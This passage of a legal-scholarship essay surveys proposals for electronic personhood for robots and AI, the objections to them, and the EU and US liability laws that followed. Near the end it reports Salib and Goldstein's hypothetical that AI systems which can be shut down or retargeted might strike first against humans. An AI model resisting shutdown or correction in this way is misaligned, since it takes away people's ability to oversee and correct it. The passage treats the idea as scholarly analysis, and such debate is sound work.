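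The resolution did not make any robot a person, and could not have done so. In the European Union, the Commission proposes legislation, and a resolution of this kind does not oblige it to propose what the Parliament suggests. Forster and Rieder go too far when they write that the Parliament called on the Commission to give autonomous robots this status. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin more accurately say that the Parliament asked for the idea to be examined. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament stated that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

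The other options in paragraph 59 were more conventional:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, as for cars, with producers or owners taking out the policy
- a compensation fund, which would do more than cover damage that no insurance pays for
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
- a choice between one general fund and separate funds for different categories, and between a single payment and regular contributions
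- an individual registration number for each robot, which would let anyone dealing with it look up its fund in a European register

Several of these resemble Beck's design, with its shared pool and public register, but the resemblance does not show where the Parliament got them. There is no evidence that it drew on Matthias. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin present the Parliament's request as an answer to the kind of gap he described but do not say that he influenced it.

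Unlike Beck, the Parliament listed the fund and the register separately from personhood, so the Commission could recommend them without it. The Commission could also recommend limited liability without personhood, though this was the feature that most clearly distinguished the corporate model from strict liability in the taxi example. If the taxi's operator had paid into a fund under the third option, the law could have capped what he owed the cyclist without making the taxi a legal person.

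## Objections to machine personhood and what legislators chose after 2017

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 gave opponents of machine personhood a concrete proposal to attack. They argued that existing law makes somebody pay for most of the damage, that a machine is too unlike a company, and that making a machine an electronic person would mostly protect its makers and operators. The European Commission's expert group rejected the idea in 2019, and the Parliament dropped it in 2020.

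### Whether victims go unpaid

Wendehorst tests the supposed gap with the example of a robot lawnmower that runs over a child's foot. German law does not make the mower's owner strictly liable, so the child has to rely on fault liability and on the manufacturer's liability for defective products. Many people fear a gap here because nobody can fully predict what the mower will do. Wendehorst replies that nobody may use a dangerous and unpredictable machine near children's feet, and that anyone who does will usually be liable for that alone. The user is at fault for switching the mower on, much as the driver with epilepsy was for setting out.

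She sees no gap for self-driving cars, because German law makes a car's keeper strictly liable for damage caused by running it, even if no human was driving. The dispute is over whether keepers should go on paying the insurance premiums when manufacturers are likely to cause most of the accidents. The German law professor Wagner (2019) likewise expects, in *Robot, Inc.*, that robots will unsettle the division of responsibility between those who make and supply products and those who own and use them. Which people or companies should pay can be settled without making the machine itself liable.

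The mower argument is strongest when the danger is obvious. If a mower has passed every safety test and run for years without an accident, a court might find that its owner took reasonable care, and the child would then have to show that the mower was defective. Lawmakers could remove this difficulty by making owners of such mowers strictly liable, as they did with cars.

Strict liability would help less with some other cases that Wendehorst raises. A pricing program might learn that people will pay far more in circumstances that usually go with an emergency, and charge them accordingly. A trader who knowingly exploited a customer's plight this way would be guilty of usury, but the trader who runs the program may know nothing about it. The programs of competing firms may also learn to coordinate their prices, which would be an illegal cartel if people did it. The law on these matters depends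 on what somebody intended or knew, and a rule about who pays for accidents does not replace it. Wendehorst accepts that there may be a gap here and suggests that lawmakers fill it with parallel rules for machines.

### Whether a machine is enough like a company

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic persons. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. The signatories included the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans and the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. The letter had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018).

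Gizmodo, a technology website, quotes one of the opponents' two main legal arguments as being that a robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the rights of humans. The sociologist James Hughes told the website that this argument was circular. It also doesn't address the proposal, since neither Matthias nor the Parliament wanted to give machines the status of human beings.

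The signatories' other argument is against the corporate model itself. They said that a robot cannot have the status of a company because that status "implies the existence of human persons behind the legal person" to represent and direct it.

Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, replies by denying that a company consists of the people in it. Drawing on sociological systems theory, he describes an organisation as a chain of communications that refers to itself as a unit and to which society attributes actions. In his view, software agents are flows of information, so society can attribute actions to them in the same way. Bayern's reply is more practical, since his memberless LLC is meant to be a company with nobody behind it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), he defends it against the prediction that courts would block such companies because they depart too far from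 legal experience or because judges fear that robots will take over.

The signatories are right that nearly all existing companies have people behind them. Even a German foundation, which has no members or owners, has a human board. But this does not show that a legal person must have people behind it, because that depends on what those people do. They make a company's decisions, speak for it in court and often stand to lose money if it is run badly. Software can make decisions, and a court could appoint somebody to speak for it, as courts do for young children, but it is much less clear that a machine has anything to lose.

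### Whether personhood would shield the people behind the machine

In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Wagner argues that electronic persons would protect manufacturers and users from liability just as companies protect shareholders and managers. Victims would bear the cost of accidents, and the people who could prevent them would have no incentive to take care.

Suppose that better sensor maintenance for the taxi in the earlier example would cost €600 a year and cut the yearly chance of the €1.5 million accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent €750 of expected damage a year, so it is worth doing.

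Under strict liability, the operator has a reason to spend the €600 on the sensors. If his insurer prices the risk accurately, he saves €500 a year in premiums and €250 in expected payments above the insured €1 million. Under the corporate model, he saves the same €500 in premiums, but the taxi's fund holds only €10,000, so the expected saving to the fund is just €5. He would be spending €600 to save €505, so he would be better off leaving the sensors alone.

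Opponents also point to the creditors of the International Tin Council, an organisation through which governments supported the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, when the price collapsed. The creditors sued the member states in the English courts, but the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the council alone. Courts rarely make the owners of a legal person pay its debts, and in this case they found no rule that allowed it.

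Defenders of electronic persons reply that the law can require the machine to have enough money. Wagner compares the proposed compensation funds to the minimum capital that some companies must have, and considers compulsory insurance more efficient. The taxi example supports his view. To cover the accident from its own fund, each taxi would need €1.5 million, so a fleet of 1,000 would have to hold €1.5 billion despite expecting only one such accident a year. Insurance would cost the fleet about €1.5 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses. It would also restore the incentive to maintain the sensors, because with full cover, maintaining them would save the operator €750 in premiums.

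The objection therefore succeeds against an underfunded electronic person but not against a fully insured one. Hawighorst does not seem very worried about abuse, since she heads her section on it "(Keine) Missbrauchsgefahr", "(no) danger of abuse". But full insurance would protect the cyclist just as well if the operator, rather than the electronic person, owed her the money.

### Teubner and Auer on partial legal capacity

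Teubner's own proposal avoids the problem of the empty fund, because he wants the operator to pay for what the machine does. He would give software a legal status in order to make people liable more often. Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, the longer article behind his 2019 summary, distinguishes three risks and matches a status to each:

- Autonomy risk arises when software makes its own decisions. It would receive partial legal capacity, and its operator would be liable for its wrongful decisions.
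- Association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The law would treat the human-machine team as a single actor.
- Network risk arises when many programs interact and nobody can tell which of them acted. The state would put everyone involved into a compulsory pool that pays for the damage.

Most of the dispute is about autonomy risk. Teubner considers software autonomous if it has to choose between alternatives, weighs several criteria to do so, and is so opaque that its programmer cannot predict or explain its choices and can only correct them afterwards. He does not require it to learn, so a language model with fixed weights could qualify, although it is not a learning automaton in Matthias's sense.

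Teubner thinks that strict liability, the usual alternative to personhood, does not address this risk. Lawmakers designed it for dangerous things that people may lawfully use, such as steam engines. If a boiler explodes and injures a worker, nobody needs to ask whether the boiler acted wrongfully. But suppose a program publishes a critical report about a company, which then loses customers. The report may be lawful, so it would be absurd to make the operator pay for every resulting loss. A court first has to weigh the interests involved and decide whether publication was wrong. Strict liability rules also usually exclude purely financial losses, which are the main kind that trading or credit-scoring software causes.

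In contract law, Teubner would close the gap in the bank example by applying the rule on employees to software, on grounds of equal treatment. Unlike Wendehorst, he thinks this is possible only if the software has some legal capacity.

The legal scholar Marietta Auer published a reply on the same day as Teubner's summary. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, considers partial legal capacity neither necessary nor suitable. Even if software communicates, she argues, it need not be a legal person, because the same reasoning would make ecosystems legal persons. If she had to choose, she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. She also rejects Teubner's use of the word "autonomy", which in private law means the ability to shape one's own affairs through law, for example by making contracts. She regards unpredictability as just a technical risk, like those in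 building work and road traffic.

Auer's best argument concerns incentives. Human representatives have a reason to stay within their authority because they may otherwise have to pay. Auer asks why anyone would program software to respond to the threat of losing its own money when it would be simpler to program it not to exceed its authority.

Auer also denies that uncompensated losses are a scandal. Damages are the exception in law, and most accidental losses stay with whoever suffers them. When software causes harm, she expects courts to develop stricter and more objective duties of care for the people who program and use it.

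Auer's argument about incentives is strong against Matthias's machine, which would pay damages from its own assets. It is weaker against Teubner's rule, under which the operator pays and so has a reason to choose and supervise the software carefully. The bank's customer would have had a claim if an employee had made the same mistake, so the fact that most losses go uncompensated is a poor reason to deny him one here. But Auer is right that none of this requires a new legal status, since courts could extend the rule on employees by analogy, as Wendehorst suggests.

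Hawighorst takes a middle position. She finds legal personality for AI feasible in theory and thinks it could clarify some questions of contract and liability law. But according to the publisher's description of her book, she concludes that it is "not currently necessary", would take considerable legislative effort, and remains a political choice. She also examines whether a single status might avoid a patchwork of separate solutions, which Beck also feared would result from rules without a status.

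### The laws that followed

The Commission asked an independent expert group to examine liability for new technologies. In its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group recommended strict liability for some AI systems. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that the group saw no need to create a new legal personality or rewrite the existing liability rules.

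The European Parliament took the same view in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It said AI systems did not need legal personality, because somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with a system that causes harm. It proposed to make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and require them to take out insurance. It would cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. Under these rules, the cyclist could claim the full €1.5 million in losses without the taxi being a legal person.

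Instead of this strict liability, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that kept fault liability but would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

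The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, did become law. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to adopt national rules implementing it. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

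The directive also requires courts, when deciding whether a product is defective, to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. The recitals, which explain the rules, state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the lift, whose manufacturer he did not hold responsible because it could not predict the controller's behaviour.

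The victim must still show that the product was defective, though a court may presume this if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. In general, a manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A child injured by Matthias's robot dog might well be able to claim under it, but the executive who missed his meeting could not.

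American legislators have been more concerned to rule personhood out:

- Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment.
- Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and for such things as plants, land, bodies of water and the weather.
- In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors, while leaving their owners and users responsible for harm.

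The lists in Idaho and Utah suggest that legislators there were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about AI. Such a general ban may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in that method is the company, not the software. The Ohio bill comes closer to stopping it, because it would bar AI systems from managing companies.

### Newer arguments for personhood

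Recent defenders of AI personhood rely less on compensation and more on influencing the AI system itself. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, an AI Frontiers article responding to bans like these, argues that an AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them. A court that could take these away might therefore give the agent a reason to obey the law, even if it could not feel fear.

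This answers Auer, who assumed that programmers could build obedience into machines. Threatening a machine's assets would add little if they could do so reliably, but may be a useful backup if they cannot. A court can already order an owner to cut off an AI system's computing power, so personhood would add most where a system has no owner or its owner has lost control of it. It would also let a potentially dangerous system accumulate resources. The article accepts that the overall effect on AI behaviour is unclear.

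The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. If people can switch such a system off or change its goals at will, it has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let both sides gain from repeated trade, giving each something to lose from a conflict. This depends on AI systems having something to offer that people cannot more easily take, and on neither side being able to win without heavy losses.

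Matthias gives machines rights so that they can meet their duties, but Salib and Goldstein start with rights because rights make peace worth keeping. Their argument also requires a machine that pursues goals over time and responds to what it might lose, whereas Matthias's insured taxi could pay the cyclist even if running out of money made no difference to its behavior.

Other recent defenders treat personhood pragmatically, as a bundle of obligations that a society can put together when it needs someone to hold to account. This view is closer to Matthias's description of personality as a useful fiction. But they reject the search for a single definition of a person, while his book set five conditions a machine had to meet before it could bear legal responsibility.
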